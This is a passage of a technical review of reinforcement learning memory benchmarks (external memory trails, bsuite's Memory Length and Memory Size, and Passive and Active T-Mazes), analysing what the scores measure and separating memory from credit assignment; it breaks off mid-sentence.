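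All the agents are memoryless. The simplest estimates the value of each action as a weighted sum of pixels, and its "capacity" is the number of weights per action. Martin and colleagues say an agent externalizes memory if it does at least as well with an artifact as a larger agent of the same design without one. They require the difference to be statistically significant over 30 runs.

They tried five fixed markings and one changing trail. The fixed markings were the shortest path to the goal, a path eight steps longer, a misleading path that heads towards the goal and then veers off, a random path, and a set of geometric landmarks. The changing trail appears behind the agent as it moves and gradually fades. The simple agents collected these average total rewards:

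| What the agent can see | 16 weights | 64 | 256 | 400 | 576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No path | 184 | 1,921 | 6,842 | 6,434 | 7,784 |
| Shortest path | 6,467 | 6,969 | 9,697 | 9,272 | 9,514 |
| Longer path | 553 | 2,655 | 8,896 | 8,874 | 9,258 |
| Misleading path | 335 | 3,134 | 7,346 | 9,143 | 9,553 |
| Random path | 146 | 3,900 | 8,292 | 8,102 | 9,005 |
| Landmarks | 193 | 2,368 | 7,657 | 7,475 | 8,509 |
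| Its own fading trail | 250 | 2,029 | 7,599 | 7,639 | 8,085 |

The shortest path has by far the largest effect. With 16 weights and a visible path, the agent collected about as much as it did with 400 weights and no path. All six markings met the criterion at one or more sizes. Martin and colleagues also trained deep Q-networks (DQN), which estimate the value of each action with a multi-layer neural network, but these gained less from the markings. A three-layer network with 16 units per layer averaged 4,313 with the shortest path and 3,658 without it. The misleading path never met the criterion for DQN, and DQN could not learn a good policy in the maze with the fading trail.

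The fading trail is the closest match to a robot that records information by moving, but its result is weaker than it looks. The agent with 256 weights and a trail collected 7,599, compared with 6,434 for the agent with 400 weights and no trail. But the agent with 256 weights and no trail collected 6,842, so part of the apparent gain comes from the 400-weight agent's unusually low score. The agent with 576 weights and no trail did slightly better than the one with 256 weights and a trail.

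These experiments also measure something other than memory for a cue. The fixed paths always lead from the same start, and no cue changes between episodes, so the weights can store the entire route. A path on the floor makes the right action easier to compute from the current image. The landmarks show this most clearly, because they help without recording anything the agent has done. Martin and colleagues say they study memory as the capacity of the function that estimates values. Among their simple agents, those with fewer weights also see a smaller part of the image, which complicates the comparison. The results support the claim that surroundings can replace some of an agent's capacity, but they don't measure how long an agent can store a cue outside itself.

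### Dependence on the cue without memory of it

The wall-following robot's turn depends causally on the light, since the robot would have turned the other way if the light had been on the other side. Its policy memory length is still 1, because its current sensor readings determine its action. Similarly, an agent that copies its previous answer stores the cue in its last action.

Mutual information expresses the difference. If the cue is equally likely to be left or right and the agent always turns correctly, then

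I(cue; turn) = 1 bit

for both the wall-follower and an LSTM in Bakker's corridor. Once the current observation is known, the two come apart:

- For the wall-follower, I(cue; turn | current observation) = 0.
- For the LSTM, I(cue; turn | current observation) = 1 bit, because the junction looks the same after either sign.

An agent with a result of zero may still have an internal record. A robot could hold the cue in its hidden state and also drive along the left wall, so the wall alone would predict its turn. To find out which one it uses, the experimenter has to separate them, for instance by lifting the robot to the other side of the corridor. A robot that relies on the wall will then turn the wrong way.

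Whether the wall-follower has a memory depends partly on what counts as part of the agent. Some philosophers hold that a notebook or a trail can be part of a creature's memory if it plays the right role in the creature's behaviour. Martin and colleagues apply three conditions from this literature: the record must be useful for decisions, it must be open to change, and some process must select what is relevant. Others have used the same conditions to argue that a slime mould's trail is external memory, and Martin and colleagues argue that their agents' trails qualify too. The fixed paths fit less well because the agent can't change them, and Martin and colleagues suggest that the conditions may need refining.

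The wall-follower can't answer once someone moves it to the centre of the corridor, and nothing in its network distinguishes a robot that saw the light from one that someone placed beside the wall. By Ni and colleagues' definition, which concerns only the policy, it has no memory beyond the current step. The broader view, which also counts information stored in the robot's position or surroundings, is reasonable for someone who wants to know whether a robot will reach its goal in a particular building. But the narrower definition is more useful for measuring how far back a trained policy conditions on events, because a score that depends on the wall is weak evidence of how the same network would do without it.

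### Closing the route

A designer can check for external storage by training a memoryless agent on the task. If it scores reliably above chance, its current observation must carry information about the cue. Several changes to the task can then remove that information, though most of them leave some gap:

- **Narrow the corridor to one square.** This is Bakker's solution, and it removes sideways position as a store. Other stores may remain. If the agent can see a clock, for instance, it can wait one extra step after a north sign and read the answer from its arrival time.
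- **Control the agent's movement during the delay.** The arrow task locks the buttons, and the corridor that Gupta and colleagues used allows only forward moves. The agent then can't use its position to record anything.
- **Move or turn the agent just before the choice.** Walton (1915), in *The Influence of Diverting Stimuli during Delayed Reaction in Dogs*, set out to disturb the posture that Hunter had stressed, and used a release box that he could easily rotate. The new position must not depend on the cue. The agent should also experience such moves in training, since otherwise it may fail out of confusion and not because it forgot.
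- **Show where the answers are only at the end.** If the cue is a colour, and a red and a blue door appear on random sides of the junction, the agent can't move towards the right door in advance. It could still adopt a private code, such as following the left wall after red and the right wall after blue, so this works best in a narrow corridor. The primate study included a related test, in which the experimenter moved the food containers during the delay while the animal watched.
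- **Give the agent two cues to hold at once.** The primate study did this too. A body can't face two boxes in different directions, but the robot that crossed its corridor diagonally shows that a path can carry more than a single left or right.

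## Memory Length in bsuite: a cue, a wait and a question

In Memory Length, the agent sees a cue, waits and then answers a question about the cue. Nothing it does while waiting changes what it sees next, so it can't store the cue by moving to a particular position. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) introduced the task as part of bsuite, a collection of small experiments that each target one ability of a learning agent. The collection also includes Memory Size, in which the agent must hold more information for a shorter time, and Umbrella Length, which delays the reward but requires no memory.

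### The task and its score

An episode of Memory Length lasts *N* steps. At step *t* the agent observes

(*c*ₜ, *t*/*N*).

The first number is the cue, which is randomly −1 or +1 at step 1 and 0 afterwards. The second is a clock that reaches 1 at the last step. The agent picks −1 or +1 at every step, but only its last pick affects the reward, which is +1 if the pick matches the cue and −1 if not. Osband and colleagues train agents at lengths from 1 to 100, so the longest delay between cue and answer is 99 steps. At *N* = 1 the cue is still visible when the agent answers.

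*Bsuite*, a guide from the reinforcement learning library DI-engine, describes a third number that the code adds, called the query. In Memory Size, the query specifies which bit the agent must report. Memory Length has only one bit, so the query is always 0 and only the clock marks the last step. The agent hardly needs the clock either, because early picks carry no penalty and it can give its answer at every step.

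Because these early picks are unscored, any agent that receives its own previous action as input can again use the copying loophole from the arrow task. Ni and colleagues list the task's policy memory length as the full *N* steps, but by their reasoning about Repeat First it should be 2.

To score an agent, Osband and colleagues use regret, the gap between the best possible reward and the reward the agent earned. A run passes if its average regret over 10,000 training episodes is below 75% of a random policy's. An agent that answers correctly with probability *p* has an average regret of 2(1 − *p*), which is 1 for a random policy. It therefore passes if

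2(1 − *p*) < 0.75, or *p* > 62.5%.

The average includes the time the agent spends learning, so an agent can fail because it learns slowly. For example, one that guesses for 8,000 episodes and then answers perfectly fails. An agent can also pass when its answers depend only weakly on the cue, as when it answers 65% correctly throughout.

The summary score is the percentage of runs that pass, so it depends on which lengths the experimenters include. Because the lengths are exponentially spaced, an agent that passes up to *N* = 30 and fails at longer lengths scores roughly log 30 / log 100, or 74%, although it handles less than a third of the range. The paper's appendix gives a different rule, with 1,000 episodes and a score that rises steadily from 0 for random play to 1 for optimal play. According to a note in DeepMind's bsuite repository, one code update will affect agents' scores, so scores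 from different versions may not be comparable.

### A cut-off at 30 steps

Osband and colleagues tested a recurrent agent called A2C and two agents without memory, DQN and a variant that explores more efficiently. In A2C, one part of the network chooses actions and another estimates how much reward will follow. The two memoryless agents learned nothing at lengths above *N* = 1. A2C did well up to *N* = 30 and performed essentially at random at every longer length.

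The sharp cut-off comes from the training setup. Osband and colleagues ran backpropagation through time over 30 steps, so in longer episodes no correction could pass from the answer back to the cue. Their 2019 result doesn't measure how long the network could have held the bit. They could have measured that by training it at 30 steps and testing it at 100, as Cherepanov and colleagues did with longer corridors in their T-maze. The standard bsuite procedure trains and scores an agent at the same length, so it can't show whether an agent failed to learn the task or failed to retain the cue.

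Later designs got past the cut-off. *Structured State Space Models for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Schroecker and colleagues, 2023) kept bsuite's actor-critic algorithm but replaced its LSTM with either a Transformer or a design called S5. Both replacements scored perfectly in the median run, unlike the LSTM. Each design was run with only five seeds, so a perfect median guarantees only that at least three of the five runs were perfect.

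S5 is a state space model, a recurrent network whose hidden state follows a linear rule:

*x*ₙ = *A* · *x*ₙ₋₁ + *B* · *u*ₙ,

where *u*ₙ is the new input and *A* and *B* are learned. To see why this helps, suppose the state is a single number that shrinks by a factor *a* at each step. With *a* = 0.99, 37% of the cue is left after 99 steps, and with *a* = 0.999, 91%. The learning signal shrinks by the same factor on its way back, so enough of it reaches step 1. The one-number network with two stable states made the opposite trade-off. The linear memory does fade in the end, but 100 steps is not long enough to expose this if *a* is close to 1. The linear rule also lets a computer process many steps in parallel, and S5 trained nearly twice as fast as the LSTM.

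*Mastering Memory Tasks with World Models* (Samsami, Zholus and colleagues, 2024) uses a related memory in its agent, R2I, which learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on episodes the model generates. The paper reports a new state of the art on several sets of memory tasks, including bsuite's. The model receives past actions as well as observations, so R2I could use the copying loophole, though this doesn't mean it did.

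Samsami and colleagues also describe a failure unrelated to forgetting. In memory-intensive tasks, the policy learned well when it received only the memory's hidden state, but learning could break down when it received the memory's output, either alone or with the hidden state. They attribute this to the inputs changing while the world model was still training, which made the policy's training unstable.

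### When actions don't change the observations

In Memory Length, an untrained agent reaches the question at step *N* whatever it does, without having to navigate, whereas in Bakker's T-maze it can wander for thousands of steps before it reaches the junction. Guessing answers the question correctly half the time, and every episode ends with an informative reward. The agent can also explore freely during the wait, since its actions before the question have no consequences.

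The delay between the decisive action and its reward is as short as in the arrow task, but the agent still has to discover that only its last pick matters. At *N* = 100, a simple learning algorithm that makes every action in a successful episode more likely would also reinforce the 99 irrelevant picks. These errors average out over many episodes, but they add noise that grows with *N*, so longer episodes can be harder to learn for reasons other than memory.

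Ni and colleagues rejected Memory Length for their experiments because it could be solved by supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known correct answers. A program that picks actions at random could record thousands of episodes and label each with its cue, and a network could then learn to predict the cue from the sequence. The network would not need to act, because its actions wouldn't change the sequences.

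A good score is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would use memory in an environment that responds to its actions. The task doesn't require the agent to look for the cue, remember it while its own movements change what it sees, or adjust as a better policy leads it into new situations. Ni and colleagues add that the next observation never depends on anything before the current one. So learning to predict observations doesn't teach an agent like R2I to store the cue. The agent learns to do that only from the reward, which comes once per episode.

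These limits matter less for measuring how far back a policy conditions on events, since movement and exploration would only complicate that measurement. The objection also suggests training the same network on labelled sequences as a control. If the network succeeds with labels at *N* = 100 but fails with reinforcement learning, its architecture can hold the bit for that long, and the problem lies in learning from rewards.

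### One bit for 99 steps, or 100 bits for one

Memory Size fixes the episode length at two steps and varies the number of bits from 1 to 100. The agent sees all the bits at step 1. At step 2 the query gives the position of one bit, and the agent must report that bit's value. The agent doesn't know the position in advance, so it has to store all the bits to answer reliably.

Holding one bit requires two distinguishable hidden states, and holding ten requires 2¹⁰ = 1,024. In Memory Length, the two states have to stay distinct for up to 99 steps, whereas in Memory Size the states have to last only one step and the learning signal passes back through a single transition. A network could easily be good at one task and poor at the other. Ni and colleagues acknowledge that their memory lengths do not measure capacity, the number of bits a policy has to hold.

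Suppose an agent stores *k* of *n* bits and guesses when the query picks one of the others. If each bit is equally likely to come up, the probability of a correct answer is

*k*/*n* + ½ · (1 − *k*/*n*) = ½ + *k*/(2*n*).

An agent that remembers five of ten bits and guesses the rest answers correctly 75% of the time. With 26 of 100 bits, it answers correctly 63% of the time, which would pass under the 75% regret rule if the agent had stored those bits from the start of training.

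Now make the wait longer, and let *r* be the probability that the agent's memory survives it. If the agent guesses whenever its memory is lost, it answers correctly with probability

½ + ½ · *r* · *k*/*n*.

An agent that keeps five of ten bits and never loses them scores 75%, and so does an agent that stores all ten but loses them all in half of its episodes. Limited capacity and poor retention can therefore produce the same total score.

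Asking for all ten bits in the same episode would distinguish the two agents. The first would get all ten right in about 3% of episodes (1 in 32), and the second in just over 50%. An easier method is to break down the single-question scores by which bit was queried, which works if the first agent always stores the same five bits. It would then score 100% on those five and 50% on the rest, while the second agent would score 75% on every bit.

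Osband and colleagues avoid this confusion by varying delay and capacity in separate tasks, but their suite also combines scores into one figure per ability. If that figure is an average, an agent that scores 100% on Memory Length and 50% on Memory Size gets the same memory score as one with the reverse results. Readers need both task scores to tell whether the agent did worse with delay or capacity.

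A low score on Memory Size doesn't necessarily mean the agent lacks capacity either. The agent has to use a number between 0 and 99 to pick out one of 100 stored values, which may be hard for a small network even if it has stored them all. It also gets little practice, because each bit is queried only about ten times in 1,000 episodes. Experimenters can check for both problems by showing the bits and the query in the same observation, because a failure there can't be due to memory.

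### Umbrella Length: a long wait for the reward

In Umbrella Length, the only decision that matters is the first one, whether to take an umbrella, and its result comes at the end of an episode of up to 100 steps. Ni and colleagues classify the task as fully observable. The agent can see everything it needs when it decides, and the consequence of that decision remains part of the state, so a memoryless policy can be optimal.

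| Task at its largest setting | Steps from cue to choice | Bits to hold | Steps from the decisive choice to its reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory Length | 99 | 1 | None |
| Memory Size | 1 | 100 | None |
| Umbrella Length | None | None | About 100 |

The hard part is learning that the first decision caused the final reward. Random rewards along the way, which don't depend on the agent's actions, hide the connection. Suppose each of 99 such rewards is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the right first decision raises the final reward from −1 to +1. The sum of the random rewards has a standard deviation of about 10, while the right decision adds only 2 to the total. An agent that compared only total rewards would need about 200 episodes with each decision before the difference reached twice its standard error. At a length of 10, it would need about 18. As Ni and colleagues point out, credit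 assignment length doesn't account for this noise.

The results of the original bsuite agents give some evidence that memory and credit assignment are separate abilities. DQN, which has no memory, did quite well on the credit assignment tasks and extremely poorly on the memory tasks. Recurrent A2C was the only agent to beat random play on the memory tasks, and it typically did worse than DQN on everything else. But the two agents also use different learning algorithms, so memory alone can't explain the difference in their results.

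## Passive and Active T-Maze: separating memory from credit assignment

In bsuite, Memory Length and Umbrella Length are different games, so an agent can do better at one for reasons unrelated to memory or credit assignment. In 2023, Ni and colleagues made a closer comparison using two T-mazes that share almost all their rules. The agent starts on the square that shows the cue in the Passive T-Maze, but starts one square away in the Active T-Maze and must move to see the cue. They trained agents in both and concluded that Transformers improve long-term memory in reinforcement learning but not long-term credit assignment. Later experiments support the claim about memory, but the claim about credit assignment is less secure because an agent in the active maze can also fail by almost never looking at the cue.

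### Memory lengths of rewards, observations and values

The policy memory length counts the recent steps that fix a policy's action. Ni and colleagues apply the same idea to three other quantities. The reward memory length is the smallest *n* for which the last *n* steps predict the current reward as well as the whole history does:

E[*r*ₜ | *h*(1 : *t*), *a*ₜ] = E[*r*ₜ | *h*(*t* − *n* + 1 : *t*), *a*ₜ] for every step *t* and every history.

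In the arrow task, the reward memory length is 11, because the reward for a press at step 11 depends on the arrow at step 1. The transition memory length is how many steps of history are needed to predict the next observation. Neither length depends on what the agent does.

A policy's value memory length in a given task is the number of recent steps needed to calculate the value of an action. That value is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes the action now and follows its policy afterwards. A policy that presses left at every question mark has a policy memory length of 1 but a value memory length of 11, because its expected reward depends on an arrow that the policy doesn't use.

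The main theoretical result, Theorem 1, connects these lengths. Among all optimal policies for a task, take one with the shortest policy memory length. Then

policy memory length ≤ value memory length ≤ *m*,

where *m* is the larger of the reward and transition memory lengths.

The proof starts with what it takes to calculate the value of an action at step *t*. Predicting rewards and observations takes at most *m* recent steps. Predicting the policy's next action takes as many steps as the policy's own memory length, but one of these is step *t* + 1, so one fewer reaches back from step *t*. For any policy, therefore,

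value memory length ≤ max(*m*, policy memory length − 1).

Now suppose the values of the chosen optimal policy depended on fewer steps than the policy itself uses. A new policy could look at only those steps and pick the action with the highest value. It would do at least as well with a shorter memory, which is impossible, because the original already had the shortest memory of any optimal policy. So the policy memory length is at most the value memory length, and combining the two results gives

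policy memory length ≤ max(*m*, policy memory length − 1).

A number can't be less than or equal to itself minus one, so the policy memory length and the value memory length are both at most *m*.

This is an upper bound on what an optimal policy needs, so a large *m* doesn't prove that a task requires a long memory. In Repeat First, *m* is the full episode, but an optimal policy needs only two steps. The gap can be just as large when a simulated robot receives the sum of its rewards at the end of the episode. The final reward depends on every step, so *m* is again the full episode. But no later action can change the rewards already earned, so the robot can ignore them and act on its current observation.

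The bound also counts steps rather than stored items. *Beyond Sliding Windows* (Nangue Tasse, Riemer and colleagues, 2025) lets an agent choose which observation to discard from a small store. In the paper's passive maze, a window of recent observations has to span the whole corridor, while a selective store has to hold only two observations, the cue and the current one. In the active maze, two stored observations are still enough, but no fixed window is guaranteed to be, because the agent can take any number of steps between the cue and the junction.

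### Credit assignment length

Ni and colleagues define credit assignment by looking forwards from an action, rather than the usual way, backwards from a reward to the actions that caused it. Let *G*ₙ(*h*, *a*) be the expected total of the next *n* rewards if the agent takes action *a* after history *h* and then follows its policy. An action that is best over the whole episode may have no higher *G*ₙ than the others when *n* is small. The credit assignment length of the history is the smallest *n* at which a best action has a strictly higher *G*ₙ than every action that is not best. A policy's credit assignment length is the largest of these over all the histories that occur under it, and a task's is the smallest over all its optimal policies.

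The length matters because many algorithms learn values one step at a time. In the simplest of these, each update passes information about a reward back by a single step, so a benefit that appears 250 steps after an action takes 250 updates to affect that action's value.

Ni and colleagues illustrate the difference between memory and credit assignment with two people opening a safe. Alice recalls a passcode she set a month ago, so her action depends on a distant event but is rewarded immediately. Bob picks up a key, keeps it in view, and opens his safe a month later. He has little to remember, but picking up the key brings no reward for a month.

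Gupta and colleagues attribute their agent's success in a 2,000-step corridor to better credit assignment, but they mean assigning credit to memories stored in the network, not to actions, as Ni and colleagues do. Their agent can only move forward in the corridor, so the reward for its one real choice comes immediately, and the credit assignment length is 1 by the definition above.

Ni and colleagues estimated these lengths for about 30 entries from published benchmarks and their own experiments. *T* stands for the full length of an episode in this selection:

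| Task | Longest episode | Shortest optimal policy memory | Upper bound *m* | Credit assignment length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive T-Maze | 1,500 | *T* | *T* | 1 |
| Active T-Maze | 500 | *T* | *T* | *T* |
| Bakker's T-maze | 70 | *T* | *T* | *T* |
| Passive Visual Match | 1,030 | *T* | *T* | at most 18 |
| Active Visual Match | 600 | *T* | *T* | *T* |
| Key-to-Door | 530 | short | *T* | *T* |
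| Repeat First | 831 | 2 | *T* | 1 |
| MiniGrid-Memory | 1,445 | at most 51 | *T* | at most 51 |
| Umbrella Length | 100 | 1 | 1 | *T* |
| Robots paid at the end | 1,000 | 1 | *T* | *T* |
| Robots with hidden velocities | 1,000 | 2 | 2 | short |

Several tasks that researchers had used to test one ability require both memory and credit assignment. Bakker's maze, for example, penalizes the agent for standing still but not for walking back, so the benefit of going forward may not appear until the agent reaches the goal.

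### Two mazes, one square apart

The Passive T-Maze has a corridor of *T* − 1 steps. The agent starts at position 0, where it sees which of two goals beyond the junction is the right one in this episode. It can move left, right, up or down, and stays where it is if it hits a wall. The episode lasts exactly *T* steps, just enough to walk to the junction and turn once. Let *x*ₜ₊₁ be the agent's position along the corridor after its action at step *t*, and let [*condition*] be 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The rewards are

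*R*ₜ = ([*x*ₜ₊₁ ≥ *t*] − 1) / (*T* − 1) for *t* ≤ *T* − 1, and

*R*ₜ = [agent reaches the right goal] for *t* = *T*.

An agent that moves right at every step stays on schedule and pays nothing. One that wastes a step falls behind, and since it can cover only one square per step, it never catches up. It pays 1/(*T* − 1) at every remaining corridor step and runs out of time before it can turn. If the first wasted step is step *s*, its total reward is

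−(*T* − *s*) / (*T* − 1).

With *T* = 11, an agent that stands still at step 4 ends with −0.7. One that falls behind at step 1 gets −1, the worst possible score.

The optimal policy moves right *T* − 1 times and then turns towards the goal it saw, which gives a return (total reward in an episode) of 0 + 1 = 1.0. A memoryless policy can also walk the corridor perfectly, because it only has to move right until it sees the junction. It then has to guess which way to turn, so its best expected return is 0 + ½ · 1 = 0.5.

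These penalties make the credit assignment length 1, since the agent is penalized immediately for a wrong move. They also prevent the copying shortcut possible in Repeat First. The agent loses its chance at the goal if it makes any corridor move other than right, so it can't use its actions to record the cue.

In the Active T-Maze the cue is at position 0 and the agent starts at position 1. The corridor from the cue to the junction is *T* − 2 steps long. The first step carries no penalty, and the schedule then allows for the detour:

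*R*ₜ = ([*x*ₜ₊₁ ≥ *t* − 1] − 1) / (*T* − 2) for 2 ≤ *t* ≤ *T* − 1.

The final reward is the same as before. The optimal policy steps left to see the cue, then walks right to the junction and scores 1.0. The best memoryless policy again scores 0.5.

An agent that skips the cue and goes straight to the junction incurs no penalty either. It arrives with two steps to spare, which leaves room for a small mistake on the way. It loses only the half point of expected reward that knowing the goal would have added, and that difference appears at step *T*. The credit assignment length therefore rises from 1 to *T*. An agent that doesn't step left at once can't visit the cue later and still reach a goal in time.

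### The 2023 results in the T-mazes

Ni and colleagues trained agents with DDQN, a version of DQN less prone to overestimating the value of actions. Some agents used an LSTM for memory and others a Transformer modelled on GPT-2, and all received the full episode as context. The researchers tried one, two and four layers and reported the best. They ran each setting with ten seeds and trained until convergence or for at most 10 million steps.

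In the passive maze, the Transformer agents solved every length from 50 to 1,500 steps. The LSTM agents began to fail at 250 steps, where their average return dropped below 0.5. Ni and colleagues did not run the LSTM beyond 1,000 steps because training took too long.

In the active maze, Transformers and LSTMs both failed at 250 steps. Transformers did better than LSTMs at around 100 steps, and adding a second layer helped up to that length, but four layers did no better than two and sometimes worse. Ni and colleagues argue that the failure must come from credit assignment. The Transformer had enough memory, since it solved the passive maze at six times the length, and the agents were reaching the junction, since their returns were above zero. They add that the penalties for falling behind leave little need for exploration.

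*When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* does not claim that Transformers are better in general. In the robot tasks with hidden positions or velocities, which need only short memory, Transformer agents usually learned more slowly than LSTM agents. The study covers only agents that learn by trial and error from their own estimates of future reward. It leaves out Transformers that learn from recorded data and systems that use a Transformer to redistribute rewards to earlier actions.

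### What a return below 0.5 means

A policy with no memory can average 0.5 in the passive maze, so an LSTM agent that averages less is doing something wrong besides forgetting the cue. It must be turning the wrong way more often than not, failing to turn at the junction, or sometimes falling behind in the corridor, where the correct action is always the same and requires no memory.

The return alone can't separate these failures. Suppose an agent that falls behind does so halfway along on average, for a return of about −0.5. If it walks perfectly in 70% of episodes and guesses at the junction, its average return is

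0.7 · 0.5 − 0.3 · 0.5 = 0.2.

An agent that remembers the cue perfectly but completes the walk in only 47% of episodes also averages about 0.2. In their conference slides, Ni and colleagues say the LSTM agents reach the junction but do not memorize correctly, and they cite positive returns as evidence. Positive returns show that the agents reached a goal in some episodes, but showing that they had forgotten the cue would require the proportion of correct turns among episodes in which they arrived on time.

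The Transformer's perfect scores don't have this problem. To earn 1.0, the agent has to walk without error and make the correct turn every time, which it can only do by remembering the cue.

### Passive Visual Match and Key-to-Door

Ni and colleagues also tested both abilities in tasks with images, adapted from *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (2018) and later work. In their Passive Visual Match, the agent moves around a 7-by-11 grid and sees only the 5-by-5 area around it. It first sees a colour, then collects apples for immediate reward, and finally must choose the matching colour from three squares. A memoryless policy can do no better than guess, which succeeds a third of the time.

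The experimenters varied the delay from 60 to 1,000 steps by lengthening the apple phase. Beyond 120 steps, the Transformer agents chose the right colour slightly more often than the LSTM agents, but both did so about a third of the time. The Transformers earned much higher total rewards because they collected more apples. So this task offers little support for the claim about long-term memory, and a reader who saw only total reward would draw the wrong conclusion.

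Ni and colleagues suggest that apples drown out the signal from the final choice, since longer episodes contain more apples but still only one bonus. In *Stable Hadamard Memory* (2024), which uses the same task, an apple is worth 1 and the final bonus 10, so an agent that goes from guessing to perfect recall gains ⅔ · 10, or about as much as seven apples. If an episode offers 200 apples, that gain is a small part of the total reward available.

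Other agents have done much better on versions of this task, two of them before 2023, so the near-chance results of 2023 are not a general limit on what agents can remember from images. The standard LSTM agent in the 2018 work could not solve the task, but *Improving the Gating Mechanism of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) reports a substantial improvement after changing only the LSTM's gates. *Towards mental time travel* (2021) lists Passive Visual Match among the tasks where its agent, which stores stretches of its past as sequences, performs well. The 2024 agent in *Stable Hadamard Memory*, which keeps a matrix of numbers and rescales each entry separately, solved the 250-step and 500-step versions perfectly. The second-best agent in that paper succeeded in 77% of episodes at 250 steps and 25% at 500. Since 25% is below the guessing rate, that agent may sometimes have failed to make any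 choice.

Key-to-Door tests credit assignment with less need for memory. The agent can pick up a key in the first phase, collects apples in the second, and reaches a door in the third. The door gives a reward only if the agent has the key. An optimal agent hardly needs to remember the key, since it should go to the door anyway, but it gets no reward for taking the key until the end. Transformer agents beat LSTM agents at delays of around 100 steps, and both struggled at 250. Ni and colleagues see this as the same pattern as in the active maze. The Key-to-Door result is better evidence for their view, because difficulty in using a remembered cue can't explain it.

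The 2018 work solved a shorter version of Key-to-Door by introducing a learning rule that, when the agent recalls an earlier moment, credits that moment with the value of the present one. After the 2023 study, *Stable Hadamard Memory* changed only the memory design and reached a high success rate on the task, while the agents it was compared with learned nothing useful. If credit assignment were wholly separate from memory, a change of memory alone should not help much. It may have helped because an agent whose memory tracks the key can learn that the door is valuable only with the key, which gives the learning algorithm a clearer value to pass back.

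### Fetching a cue the agent can't yet use

Reaching the junction in the active maze shows that an agent has learned to walk. It doesn't show that the agent has tried stepping left at the start often enough to find out that this is useful. Suppose an agent walks perfectly, visits the cue with probability *f*, and makes a turn that depends on the cue with strength *u*, where *u* is 0 for guessing and 1 for always following it. By the same reasoning as in the arrow task, its expected return is

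½ + ½ · *f* · *u*.

Visiting the cue more often helps in proportion to *u*, and using it better helps in proportion to *f*, so when both are close to zero, improving either one alone gains almost nothing. An agent with *f* = *u* = 0.1 scores 0.505, which is hard to distinguish from guessing.

*More Than Irrational* (2025) shows how strongly *f* can depend on memory. In a simulated T-maze, the agent can visit a side room to see an object that marks the goal. With perfect memory, it learned to visit the room once and go straight to the goal. When its memory failed 40% of the time, it learned to observe the object for longer. With no memory, it learned to skip the room and guess, which is sensible since it couldn't use what it would see there. So an agent that ignores the cue may have a memory problem as well as a credit assignment problem.

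The definition of credit assignment length doesn't capture this early stage. A credit assignment length of *T* describes optimal policies, which already use the cue. If an agent walks well but guesses at the junction, every first action leads to the same expected return, so no first action is better than another over any number of steps. Applied literally, the definition gives this agent a credit assignment length of 1 at the start.

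The exploration schedule makes the problem worse. At each step the agents take a random action with some probability ε, which falls from 1 to 1/*T* over the first tenth of training. Ni and colleagues chose the final value so that about 37% of episodes contain no random action at any corridor length, and they call this critical to solving the mazes. It protects the walk, but it also makes the first step almost deterministic. In a 250-step maze, a random first action sends the agent left with probability

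1/250 · 1/4 = 1/1,000.

The published settings list 4,000 training episodes for the active maze, half as many as for the passive one. After the first 400, an agent that prefers to go right would visit the cue by chance in only three or four of the remaining 3,600 episodes, and would then complete the corridor without a mistake in about half of those. During the first 400, it visits the cue much more often but acts so randomly that it almost never reaches a goal afterwards. Some agents may prefer left from the beginning, so this estimate doesn't apply to every seed, but it suggests that many agents saw very little evidence that the cue was worth visiting.

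Discounting also affects the active maze more than the passive one. The agents count a reward *n* steps away at 0.99ⁿ of its size. For an agent that already uses the cue perfectly, the half point gained by fetching it is worth, at the first step of a 250-step episode,

0.5 · 0.99²⁴⁹ ≈ 0.04.

The network has to detect the small difference between two first actions, which is about 0.18 at 100 steps. In the passive maze, the reward comes immediately after the turn at the junction, so discounting doesn't shrink the reward for using the cue.

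The failure at 250 steps therefore probably reflects problems with both exploration and credit assignment. The agent first has to try fetching the cue and using it in the same episode, which depends largely on exploration. Once that sometimes works, the agent has to learn that its first action contributed to the reward, which is credit assignment in the sense of Ni and colleagues. An experimenter could separate the two problems by starting some episodes on the cue square, so that the agent learns to use the cue without having to fetch it, and by keeping the first action random in some of the others. If the agent then used the cue whenever it had seen it but still didn't learn to fetch it, credit assignment would be the better explanation.

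*Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026) uses a schedule that addresses the exploration problem. In its T-maze, the agent acts randomly inside the corridor with a probability of 0.5 divided by the corridor length. At the first decision and the last ones before the junction, it uses the general exploration rate, which falls to 0.05. With four actions, this schedule would send the agent left at the first step in at least 1.25% of episodes, over ten times as often as the 2023 schedule at 250 steps. For Key-to-Door, the exploration rate falls during each episode, so the agent explores most in the phase that contains the key.

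### Reruns with more training

The experiments in *MATE* come closest to a rerun of both mazes. They use DDQN again, with the same discount factor and the same kind of exploration schedule, and compare an LSTM and a GPT-2-style Transformer with a new design that simply adds up a learned summary of every step. A cue enters this sum once, and no later step overwrites it. Several other settings changed as well:

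| | Ni and colleagues, 2023 | *MATE*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training episodes in the active maze | 4,000 | 80,000 |
| Reported result | Average of 10 seeds | Best of 2 runs |
| What the agent observes | Markers for special squares | Its coordinates |
| Penalty | For being behind schedule | For each step without progress |
| First step towards the junction | Possible | Blocked |
| False cue at the start | No | Yes |

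In the passive maze, the results match those of 2023. The Transformer and the new design both scored optimally at every length from 200 to 600 steps, while the LSTM got worse as the corridor grew. In the active maze, the new design maintained its performance at all lengths. The LSTM performed comparably up to 400 steps but declined at 600, and the Transformer did worse than it had in the passive maze.

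Using the same learning algorithm, an LSTM handled the active maze at lengths where both designs had failed in 2023, so the 250-step limit was not a fixed limit of LSTMs or DDQN. Longer training is a likely reason for the improvement. By the earlier estimate, an agent that prefers not to fetch the cue would still fetch it by chance about 45 times in a 400-step maze after its exploration rate had settled, compared with three or four times in the original experiment. But *MATE* also gave the agent its position and made skipping the cue less attractive by blocking the direct route for one step. The comparison can't show which change mattered. The result is also the best of two runs, so it shows that success is possible but not how often it happens.

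The changed penalty matters too. Under the 2023 rule, an agent that has fallen behind pays the same amount at each later corridor step whatever it does, so the rest of the episode teaches it nothing about walking. The rule in *MATE* charges

(1 − squares moved forward) / corridor length

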